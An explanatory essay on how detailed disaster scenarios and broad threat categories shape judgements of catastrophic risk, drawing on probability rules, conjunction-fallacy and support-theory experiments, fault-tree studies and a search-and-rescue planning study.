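# Detailed scenarios and broad threat categories in reasoning about catastrophic risk

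## What is the difference between a detailed scenario and a broad threat category?

Governments, insurers and researchers describe the disasters they prepare for in two main ways. A detailed scenario describes a future as a chain of specified events, all of which must happen for it to come true. A broad threat category is a class of events that counts as having happened if any one of many different routes occurs. The choice between them affects how likely a threat seems, how much people will spend on it, and whether that spending helps if events unfold differently. The choice matters most for global catastrophic risks, which could seriously harm people worldwide, including existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. There are few past cases of such disasters to count, so estimates depend heavily on how people describe the threat.

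"The taxi gets a puncture on the ring road, the driver has no spare, and I reach the gate after it closes" is a detailed scenario. "I miss the flight" is a broad category, which also covers missing it because of a dead alarm clock or a long queue at security. In catastrophic risk, "a technician carries a modified influenza virus home from a particular laboratory next January, and it reaches four continents before any government closes its airports" is a detailed scenario, and "a pandemic kills more than ten million people in the next thirty years" is a broad category. If the laboratory story came true in every detail except the month, and the pandemic killed more than ten million people, the detailed prediction would be false but the broad one would still be true.

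Professional planners use the word "scenario" somewhat differently. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected definitions from the scenario-planning literature and found a fair amount of agreement that a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the external forces at work in it, and that it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. Here, a detailed scenario is one such story on its own, which is how most people outside the profession encounter scenarios.

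The difference is also one of degree. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treated a risk analysis as a list of things that can happen, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage. They called these entries scenarios but pointed out that each was really a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different results. The taxi's puncture is a category in the same way. Any description in words leaves some details open, so the useful question about two descriptions is whether one is a more specific case of the other.

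### Two rules of probability

When one does, the conjunction rule applies:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Every future in which A and B both happen is a future in which B happens, so A and B together cannot be more probable than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, stress that this rule holds whether or not A and B are independent. They also found that people, including professional forecasters, regularly violate it. For example, a puncture with no spare in the boot is at most as likely as a puncture. Adding a detail to a scenario lowers its probability unless the rest of the scenario already makes that detail certain.

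The sum rule gives the probability of a category C that can come about by routes 1 to n, or by some route U that nobody has named:

$$P(C) = P(R_1) + P(R_2) + \dots + P(R_n) + P(U)$$

In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. The addition works because nobody is in both groups. When routes to a disaster overlap, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so an analyst first has to redefine the routes so that they don't overlap, for instance by classifying each disaster by what triggered it.

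The last term, P(U), is the easiest to forget. Kaplan and Garrick discussed it in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants. The critics objected that analysts can list only finitely many of the infinitely many possible accidents, and they worried about the ones the analysts never thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and added an "other" category, which makes the list logically complete. They proposed to estimate that category's probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using the fact that no such accident had yet occurred.

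Suppose that unlisted disasters arrive at a steady average rate. If the rate is one a century, the chance of a century without one is about 37%. At one in a thousand years it is about 90%, and at one in ten thousand about 99%. A hundred years without an unlisted disaster is therefore some evidence against the highest of these rates but almost no help in distinguishing the lower two, and rates like those are the ones in dispute for the worst catastrophes. Kaplan and Garrick also note that if an unlisted accident had happened, they would have put it on the list. The count for "other" therefore stays at zero however often surprises come. A better check would be to find old lists and see how many later disasters were missing from them.

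Both rules apply to a hypothetical country whose food supply has a 2.0% chance of collapsing within ten years.

| Route to collapse | Probability in ten years |
|---|---|
| Route A | 0.4% |
| Route B | 0.6% |
| Route C | 0.5% |
| Unnamed routes | 0.5% |
| Any collapse | 2.0% |

The routes do not overlap, and each of the three named ones is a detailed scenario. Route B is the most likely, at 0.6%, but it makes up less than a third of the 2.0% total, so an official who considers only B leaves out 1.4 percentage points. Adding up the three named routes gives 1.5%, which still leaves out 0.5 points. If a consultant adds a culprit and a date to route B, the probability of that more specific scenario cannot exceed 0.6%, and it will be a good deal lower if those details are guesses.

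A category is at least as probable as any scenario inside it, but it may be less probable than a scenario outside it. For example, a fairly detailed story about a familiar danger, such as snowmelt flooding a certain river town next spring, may well be more probable than all kinds of food collapse combined.

### Forecasts, prompts and tests

It would be easy to conclude that detailed scenarios are simply bad. But that depends on what somebody is using the scenario for.

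A detailed scenario can be used as a forecast. If someone predicts that the country's food supply will fail by route B, the 0.6% probability of route B is enough reason to reject the prediction. Even if a collapse were certain, there would be a 70% chance that it would happen by another route.

Tversky and Kahneman strongly criticise the use of scenarios as a main tool for judging probability, but they accept that scenarios can also stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on a judged probability. By the sum rule, for example, anyone who accepts 0.6% for route B must give the whole category at least 0.6%. *the use of scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation, calls plausibility a great virtue in a scenario but warns analysts against keeping to the most plausible or conventional ones, since history tends to produce sequences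 that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. Even an improbable scenario can be a useful prompt if it brings to mind a route that was previously counted in the "unnamed" row. Naming that route moves some probability from the "unnamed" row to another and, if the original estimates were sound, leaves the total unchanged.

The remaining use of a detailed scenario is to test a plan. Suppose a fire warden runs a drill in which a fire starts in the kitchen at ten in the morning and smoke blocks the east stairs. This exact fire will almost certainly never happen, but the drill still shows whether people can leave the building without the east stairs. Many other fires could close those stairs, and so could a gas leak. The drill would be less useful if it tested a part of the plan that hardly anything else would test. The value of fixing a weakness is proportional to the total probability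 of the events that could expose it, and those events form a broad category.

Low probability, then, refutes a scenario only as a forecast. Authors rarely say whether they mean a scenario as a forecast, so readers have to guess. One reader of *Burdensome Details*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, commented that people who present detailed futures mostly mean "something like this will happen". The reader's example is *Frankenstein*, which has about zero chance of coming true as written but conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than a general warning would. This seems right but incomplete, and the same reader concedes that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself. "Something like this" is also an undefined category, and nobody can give it a definite probability until the author explains what would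 count as like the scenario.

In the essay, Yudkowsky advises taking each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it. When a futurist describes a descent into nanotechnological war in which China breaks an arms control agreement, he asks why it would be China.

### The case for defending against the category

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to keep China from waging a nanotechnological war than for an engineered defence that would work whoever launched the attack. (These hypothetical weapons would rely on molecular-scale machinery.) The threat from a named enemy is more vivid and more alarming. He argues that the general defence is more useful because the threat it addresses is vaguer, covering an attack by China as well as attacks by anyone else. Measures that make humanity harder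 to extinguish by any means, such as colonising space, would be more valuable still, in his view.

The argument makes a psychological claim and a practical one. Yudkowsky is right to hedge the psychological claim with "might", because he extrapolates from experiments on probability judgements and travel insurance and did not ask anyone to pay for either defence. The practical claim, that the broader defence is better, holds if other things are equal, a condition he leaves unstated, and diplomacy and engineering differ in many other ways. The category is at least as probable as the scenario, but a planner wants to know how much risk each measure removes and at what price, which can't be worked out from the two rules. If China accounted for most of the danger, a highly reliable treaty could do more good than a shield that nearly always leaked.

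Detail can also produce false comfort. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses nanotechnological war because a UN commission will develop the technology first, prevent its spread until a shield exists, and end up with a shield that stops every accidental or malicious attack indefinitely. Safety here depends on a chain of specified events, while disaster is the broad category because it can occur if any link fails. Five independent conditions that are each 90% likely will all hold only about 59% of the time. On Yudkowsky's account, human extinction in the coming century is also a broad category, since it could result from any known risk or from a cause nobody foresaw, though he says this makes an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy" for a futurist.

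Yudkowsky credits the security technologist Bruce Schneier with noticing the problem in American counter-terrorism. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) complained that officials were defending the country against particular film-like stories instead of against terrorism. His examples include anthrax from crop dusters and scuba divers armed with almanacs. Airports banned small blades after hijackers used them, and made every passenger take off their shoes after one man hid a bomb in his. Such security, he wrote, "only works if we guess right". A government that spends billions protecting subways has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a bus instead.

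Schneier accepts that some targets are more attractive than others, such as aircraft, where a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. He attributes the pattern mostly to incentives. Voters reward visible action, and a tunnel manager has done his job if the bomb goes off in a different tunnel. Officials also know that after an attack on a chemical plant, the public will ask why nobody had protected chemical plants and won't accept "we didn't know the target" as an answer. Schneier would move money into intelligence and investigation, which can stop terrorists whatever they are planning, and into emergency response, which limits the harm from any kind of attack. He also wants the country to face the consequences of its foreign policy.

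His column also argues that guards on the subway push attackers towards less-defended places, so commuters may be safer while the public as a whole is no safer. He gives no figures for how often this happens. If he is right, the terms in the sum rule are not fixed when an intelligent opponent chooses among the routes. In the invented country, closing off route A would cut the total from 2.0% to 1.6% if route A were a drought. If it were sabotage, the saboteurs could switch to route C, and the total might hardly change.

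This difference between droughts and saboteurs became the point of dispute when Schneier widened his category to include natural disasters. In *Toward a Truly Safer Nation*, written after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, Schneier argued that terrorist attacks and natural disasters have different causes but much the same aftermath, so money for emergency response helps with both. He pointed to the city's police, who had no backup when power cuts shut down their main communications system and could not talk to one another. In *Bruce Schneier: Wrong on Katrina, Wrong on Terrorism*, Dan Verton (2005), a former intelligence officer who edited a homeland security magazine, objected to nearly all of this. He blamed the failure on leaders who did not use the buses, troops and supplies they already had. He also denied that preparing for one kind of disaster prepares a country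 for the other. Terrorists study their targets and time their attacks, while a hurricane does neither and gives days of warning.

Verton is clearly right about prevention, but Schneier had already conceded this when he wrote that the causes differ. The point about warning time is stronger because warning time also affects response. Backup radios would help a city after a storm or a bomb, but a plan to bus people out two days ahead would help only with the storm.

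## Why can added detail make a catastrophe seem more likely?

Yudkowsky's guess that people would overpay for protection against a named enemy is based on experiments about probability judgements. Of these, Tversky and Kahneman's 1982 experiments are the closest to catastrophic risk. In April of that year, they asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia how likely certain events were to happen in 1983. Half the students judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that causes a flood just as deadly. The students gave the earthquake scenario the higher estimate, even though an earthquake is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

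In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. Again, each person saw only one version of a question.

| Event in 1983 | Event alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |
| Complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russian invasion of Poland) |
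| 30% fall in American oil consumption (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |

All three differences are statistically significant, but they are small on the scale people used. It had nine steps, from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more", and the table gives geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate. Two neighbouring steps were 0.1% and 0.5%, so adding Poland raised the typical forecaster's answer by about one step, and adding the earthquake raised the typical student's by less. But the estimate with Poland is still more than three times the one without it, and ratios matter when deciding which of several unlikely disasters deserves money.

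No forecaster contradicted himself, because none saw both versions. Tversky and Kahneman use "conjunction fallacy" only for people who compare the two statements directly and still judge the detailed one more likely. They call a mismatch between groups a "conjunction error". They think separate groups are the more realistic test, since people in real life seldom have the broader event in front of them to compare. An official briefed on a Californian earthquake is in the same position as the second group of students.

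### Details that fit and details that explain

Added detail can make an outcome seem more likely, though it doesn't always. Tversky and Kahneman argue that it does so when it makes the outcome better match the picture people already have of a person or situation. They call this match representativeness. Their best-known example is Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Bank telling doesn't fit the sketch of Linda, so adding feminism, which does, makes the option seem a better description of her.

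When the researchers dropped the sketch and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone got the order right. This result may overstate the sketch's importance, because *The Conjunction Effect* reports substantial error rates even without one, and even when people had incentives and feedback for correct answers.

A detail can also make a scenario seem more likely by supplying a cause. In another problem, Mr F. is picked at random for a health survey of men in British Columbia. 58% of students thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers changed the longer statement to "Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G. is over 55", the error rate fell to 29%. Both versions combine a heart attack with being over 55, but age helps to explain the heart attack only when both details are about the same man.

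Adding a motive can likewise make a crime seem more likely. One problem described Mr P., an exporter with a smuggling conviction. 23% of students ranked the claim that he had killed an employee as more likely than the claim that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the first claim added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. This motive excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. From several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to raise the estimate if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and is not something people would have thought of unprompted. An invasion of Poland arguably met all these conditions in the summer of 1982, when the country was under martial law.

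They add a suggestion about how a cause affects the number people write down. The probability that both things happen is

$$P(\text{invasion and break}) = P(\text{invasion}) \times P(\text{break} \mid \text{invasion})$$

where the last term is the probability of a break if the invasion has already happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion 1% and thinks a break would follow one invasion in five. The right answer is then 0.2%. But the question that comes naturally is "if they invaded, would relations be cut?", and its answer is 20%. A forecaster who starts from 20% and knows it is too high may still not come down far enough.

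The health survey gives some support for this. Students who committed the fallacy estimated, on average, that 45% of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group was asked the easier question of what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and estimated 59%. If the first group had simply answered the easier question, the two figures would have been about equal. Instead, the easier question seems to have raised their estimate.

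### What imagining an event does

Some cases are also easier to bring to mind than the class they belong to. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", and they listed 6.4 on average. Students asked for seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place listed only 2.9, although every word ending in "ing" would have counted. The median estimates of how many such words appear in four pages of a novel were 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth place. If people judge how common something is by how easily they think of examples, a vivid special case can seem more common than the whole category that includes it.

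Picturing the event in a scenario may be enough to make it seem more likely. Earlier experiments had found that people who explain a hypothetical event come to expect it more, perhaps because explaining it builds up causal connections. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, set out to show that ease of imagining could raise expectations by itself. The first of his two experiments involved 97 undergraduates and the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning, and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, an online account of the research, imagining an outcome was enough to make people judge it more likely afterwards.

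The sample is small, and an election between two famous candidates differs greatly from a catastrophe that nobody has seen. But the design is useful because it isolates the effect of imagining an outcome. Both groups judged the same election, so nobody had to compare a longer statement with a shorter one, and being told to picture a Carter victory gave no evidence that Carter would win.

Mock jurors in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* seem to have behaved similarly. They read about a murder defendant who claimed that his DNA matched the evidence only by coincidence. They gave his claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

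### Is the mistake only in the wording?

Many psychologists have doubted that people who choose the feminist bank teller are reasoning badly. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that these people are sensibly answering a different question. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible. Listeners also assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. The sketch of Linda would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so people choose a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

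To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich solve the Linda problem and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who was not a native speaker of German. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and twelve of those fifteen gave no mathematical explanation of the word. In a second experiment, some students in Salzburg first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the sketch before they reached the probability question. Of these students, 59% then broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the probabilities. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the figures were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer say they cannot explain why thinking aloud made the difference so much bigger.

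That is a good argument about Linda, but it explains much less about the forecasts. The analysts in Istanbul had to choose a percentage, and it is hard to see how 0.47% could mean "a credible story". Tversky and Kahneman also found the same error without using the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but it has a more typical share of greens. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

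Another possibility is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also gave practising physicians a similar problem about symptoms, and the error rate averaged 91%. Of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among others, not the patient's only one.

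People can have a legitimate reason to prefer the more detailed statement, because it may be more useful. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though it is less likely to be right. A minister may want the Polish scenario for the same reason, since he can't act on a forecast that "relations will break down somehow". Tversky and Kahneman doubt that this explains errors in bets and numerical estimates, and they are probably right, but it may help explain why detailed forecasts find an audience.

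### Two rivals and a replication

Hertwig next suggested that the word "and" might explain the results. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and feminists" might mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, a group that really is larger than the bank tellers alone. Kahneman disagreed, and the two ran experiments together with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fell into a given category. Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which hardly allows the "either group" reading, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

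Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. They had registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. The averages for Linda, out of 100, were these:

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
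|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one extra category to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no extra categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five extra categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no extra categories | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held when students also judged other categories, but Hertwig's held when they judged only one. Kahneman called the second result a complete surprise. He later suggested that people who see a single category read it more carefully and notice what "and are" rules out. But the replication also used single categories, and both phrases roughly doubled the estimate. Confusion over "and" therefore looks like a poor explanation of the Linda result, and Kahneman's later explanation may not have been needed.

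The replication also found that the effect doesn't always occur. Both teams used a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. In 2021 people estimated that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so the estimates were in the correct order. Mellers and colleagues had also found no effect for James in their first experiment, though they did in their third. Tversky and Kahneman had said from the beginning that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't measure how often people make such errors elsewhere. The replication tested character sketches, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't confirm the estimates for floods and diplomatic crises.

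Hertwig's further objection does apply to the forecasts. He distrusts any comparison between people who saw different questions, and he cites an article by Michael Birnbaum on how to show by this method that 9 is greater than 221. Someone who rates a number on its own has to choose what to compare it with, and the number itself may influence that choice. Percentages reduce the problem because they have a fixed meaning, but they may not remove it for people who have no firm idea how 0.1% differs from 0.5% and just want to say "very unlikely".

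### Which of the two estimates is wrong?

If the forecasters did mean their percentages, the conjunction rule means that 0.47% and 0.14% can't both be right. The 0.14% estimate for the diplomatic break alone may be too low. A forecaster asked for the chance of a break, with no cause given, might run through a few possibilities and never think of Poland. A colleague whose question mentions the invasion might realise that it is a real danger and could lead to a break, and so give a higher estimate.

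Tversky and Kahneman describe the Californian earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could come about. They say that people overestimate the events that come easily to mind, underestimate the others, or both. The historical outcome doesn't settle which, because it was over 99% likely on either estimate that the Soviet Union would not invade Poland in 1983 and that its relations with Washington would survive, as happened.

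The oil question is more informative. Tversky and Kahneman speculate that anyone who considers a large fall in oil consumption will think of a price rise on their own. If so, oversight should matter less there. The gap was smaller, with the detailed estimate 1.6 times the plain one instead of 3.4 times, but it did not disappear. Oversight also can't explain the mistake by students who had both statements about Mr F. in front of them, or why picturing a Carter victory made one seem more likely, since everybody knew that Carter was running. Both kinds of mistake probably occur, and the forecasting studies don't show how much each contributed.

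Anyone who finds such a mismatch in his own estimates should therefore not automatically lower the detailed one. If he still believes 0.47% for the Polish route after reconsidering it, and thinks that half of all breaks would happen without an invasion, he has to raise his estimate for a break by any route to 0.94%, nearly seven times the first group's estimate. Looking for those other routes is a form of unpacking, which has its own effect on estimates.

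### What reduces the error

Some small changes to a question greatly reduce the error rate. In the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Reversing the order of the two conditions made no real difference. The error rate fell to 31% when Tversky and Kahneman had students estimate the percentage of men over 55 before answering the other questions. It fell to 25% when they described a sample of 100 men and asked "how many" instead of "what percentage", and to 11% when they made both changes.

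They think counts help because people picture actual groups of men, one inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think counts help mainly because "how many" has only mathematical meanings. In their own test with counts, none of 20 students broke the rule on the Linda problem. Counts have helped less in other researchers' tests, where Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that errors fell by 4 to 50 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from asking people to estimate a number instead of ranking the options, which helps even without counts. For Linda, this seems to account for about 30 of the roughly 70 percentage points separating the usual version from the one with counts.

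Statistical training also helps, within limits. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements together, only 36% made the error in the Linda problem. But Tversky and Kahneman found that training made no difference when each person rated only one of the two statements. Training helped people recognise the rule when the question made it apparent, but didn't change their impression of Linda.

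Stating risks as counts has the same weakness. Both Mellers and colleagues and Chandrashekar and colleagues asked about "100 people like Linda" throughout, and people who saw only the combined category still often gave it too high a number. Rewriting a 0.5% risk as 5 in 1,000 will probably do little for an official who reads only the detailed scenario. He would also have to invent a population to count, because catastrophes don't come in samples of 100.

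The other change carries over more easily, because it only requires asking an additional question. Before estimating the chance of an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break, a forecaster can write down the chance of the invasion and the chance of a break from any cause. If he gives the invasion 0.3%, he can see that 0.47% for both events must be too high.

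## Why are broad categories judged less likely than the sum of their parts?

The forecasters who put a break in US–Soviet relations at 0.14% may not have thought of Poland. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory that covers this kind of oversight. *Support Theory* (1994) starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities. "Support" is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. It may come from a statistic, an easily recalled example, or a resemblance like the one between Linda and a feminist.

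If exactly one of A and B must be true, the theory gives the judged probability of A as

$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where s is support. Only the ratio matters, so support needs no particular unit.

The theory also makes an assumption about unpacking, which means replacing a broad description with a list of the particular cases it contains. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as their example. "Homicide" gets no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". That longer description gets no more than the two kinds of homicide get in total when people consider each one separately:

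$$s(H) \le s(H_a \text{ or } H_s) \le s(H_a) + s(H_s)$$

There are two likely reasons. Listing a category's parts can remind people of cases they had overlooked, and it can make cases they already had in mind more prominent.

### A pandemic with invented numbers

Suppose a health minister is considering whether a pandemic will kill more than ten million people in the next thirty years. She feels 20 units of support for "yes" and 80 for "no", so she puts the chance at 20%. An adviser then asks about "a pandemic that starts with an animal virus, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release". If those are the only possible origins, the question hasn't changed, but the list raises her support for "yes" to 30.

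The adviser could instead ask how likely it is that the first such pandemic will have each of these origins. Considered separately, the origins get 16, 12 and 12 units. Her answers now also depend on what she compares each origin with. The alternative to "an animal virus" includes the other two kinds of pandemic as well as no pandemic, but she may think only of no pandemic.

| What the minister judges | Calculation | Result |
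|---|---|---|
| "A pandemic" | 20 / (20 + 80) | 20% |
| "A pandemic", with the three origins listed | 30 / (30 + 80) | 27% |
| Each origin separately, remembering the other two | 16/120 + 12/120 + 12/120 | 33% |
| Each origin separately, forgetting the other two | 16/96 + 12/92 + 12/92 | 43% |

The minister's total has more than doubled, although she has learned nothing new about viruses. People show subadditivity when they judge a whole less probable than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts.

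Unpacking the other side lowers the estimate instead. If the adviser lists ways a pandemic might be avoided, such as early quarantine or a quick vaccine, support for "no" might rise from 80 to 100. Her estimate for "a pandemic" would then drop from 20% to 17%.

Koehler and colleagues also found that the excess grows when the evidence fits every possibility. They told 115 people at Stanford that each of several students was majoring in one of four social sciences, and named one course the student had taken. Participants then judged the probability of each major separately. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit most social sciences, than when it was French literature or physics. If disasters work the same way, news that makes every route to a pandemic look more plausible will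 also make the sum of separate estimates less reliable.

### Doctors and the diseases nobody named

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors and medical students. They described a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All knew the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

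"None of the above" on the short list covers the three extra diseases and everything else, so it should get the same probability as those entries combined on the long list. It averaged 50%, while the long-list entries totaled 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% on the short one and 16% on the long one.

The researchers say the long list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had missed, or drawn more attention to ones they had already considered. Attention probably played a part, since appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in that spot and few doctors could have forgotten it.

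The next experiment gives better evidence for attention. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old retired farmer who had had a heart attack. Each physician judged just one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
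| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The physicians knew that a patient who doesn't live ten years will die sooner, and they knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. The average estimate for each of the four outcomes was higher than its frequency in published research.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply overestimate whatever they are asked about. They gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto, asking half for the chance that he would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, whereas general overestimation would have pushed the total above 100%. The theory predicts this result because, with only two possibilities, naming one makes the other obvious. A government that asked some officials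 for the chance of a war and others for the chance of no war might therefore get figures that add up to about 100%, even if both groups had forgotten half the ways a war could start.

Naming more possibilities can also change what people decide to do. Another 148 Toronto students read about a journalist with lupus, a fever, a headache and tenderness over her sinuses. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half's version also named four more serious conditions, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second.

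This experiment is the closest to a planner's problem, but its result is also the easiest to explain in another way. The students may have taken the mention of a brain infection as a hint from whoever wrote the question. Redelmeier and colleagues answered a similar objection to their probability results by saying that hints couldn't explain the 99% total, and that the Tel Aviv physicians knew about the other questions. Neither reply deals with the scan. The experiment also can't show which group made the better decision, because the patient was invented.

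### The "other" row is too small

Engineers face the same problem when they use a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked students to divide 100 typical failures among the categories in a fault tree for a car that won't start. Some students saw six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a residual category, "all other problems". Others saw only three of those branches and the same residual category.

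If people noticed what was missing, "other" should have grown to include everything the full-tree group gave to the deleted branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how far short it fell:

| Who saw a shortened tree | Branches deleted | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
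| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Most of the probability from the omitted branches went to the remaining ones. With the first shortened tree, for example, the probability students assigned to the battery rose from 26% to 43%. This happened even though the instructions had warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

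The last column tests consistency, because its figures come from the estimates people gave when they saw the full tree, not from a count of real breakdowns. A longer list may lead people to overestimate the causes it names. People show a similar tendency when they divide money among the items on a list. The question also asked for counts out of 100, a format that greatly reduced errors in the Linda problem. *Support Theory* likewise reports less subadditivity when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, but the format clearly didn't prevent it here.

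In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list of threats can make the total danger look smaller as well as dividing it up wrongly, and for disasters the first error is probably more serious. Adding an "other" row, as Kaplan and Garrick did, won't correct the total if people assign it too little probability.

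Slovic and colleagues give cases in which engineers missed something important. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Slovic and colleagues also mention that about one in 300 dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, though engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. This failure rate is useful because it includes failures from causes nobody had thought of.

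### Looking for a lost hunter

When search and rescue teams plan a search, they divide the search area into segments and give each one a probability. They must also give a probability to a residual category, the "rest of the world", in case the missing person has left the area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested 32 men with experience of planning searches. He gave them a map of a Nova Scotia forest and an invented case of a missing deer hunter. Lakes and streams enclosed most of the search area, leaving only a few ways out.

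Half the planners first estimated the chance that the hunter had left the search area, and then estimated the chance of each of five possible exit routes. On average, they put the chance that he had left at 19%, but their average estimates for the five routes added up to 72%. When they estimated the chance that he had left again, they put it at 22%. The other half went through the segments inside the search area, and their estimate that he had left fell from 16% to 14%.

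The gap between 19% and 72% is large, but the second answer matters more for the search, and it hardly changed. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their overall estimate for the possibility they had just unpacked, although the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Perhaps the planners wanted to stay consistent with their first answer, which the doctors in Redelmeier's study had no reason to do. Experience didn't seem to prevent the effect. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners showed it, compared with three of the 16 less experienced ones, though that difference could easily be chance.

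A low starting probability for the "rest of the world" can delay a rescue. Suppose teams search the whole area and find nothing, although they had an 80% chance of finding the hunter if he was there. A planner who started with a 17% chance that he had left should now put it at about 51%. One who started with 5% should put it at only about 21%, and may well order another search of the same woods. Hill says that searches most often fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person has left the search area and the planners have not extended it soon enough.

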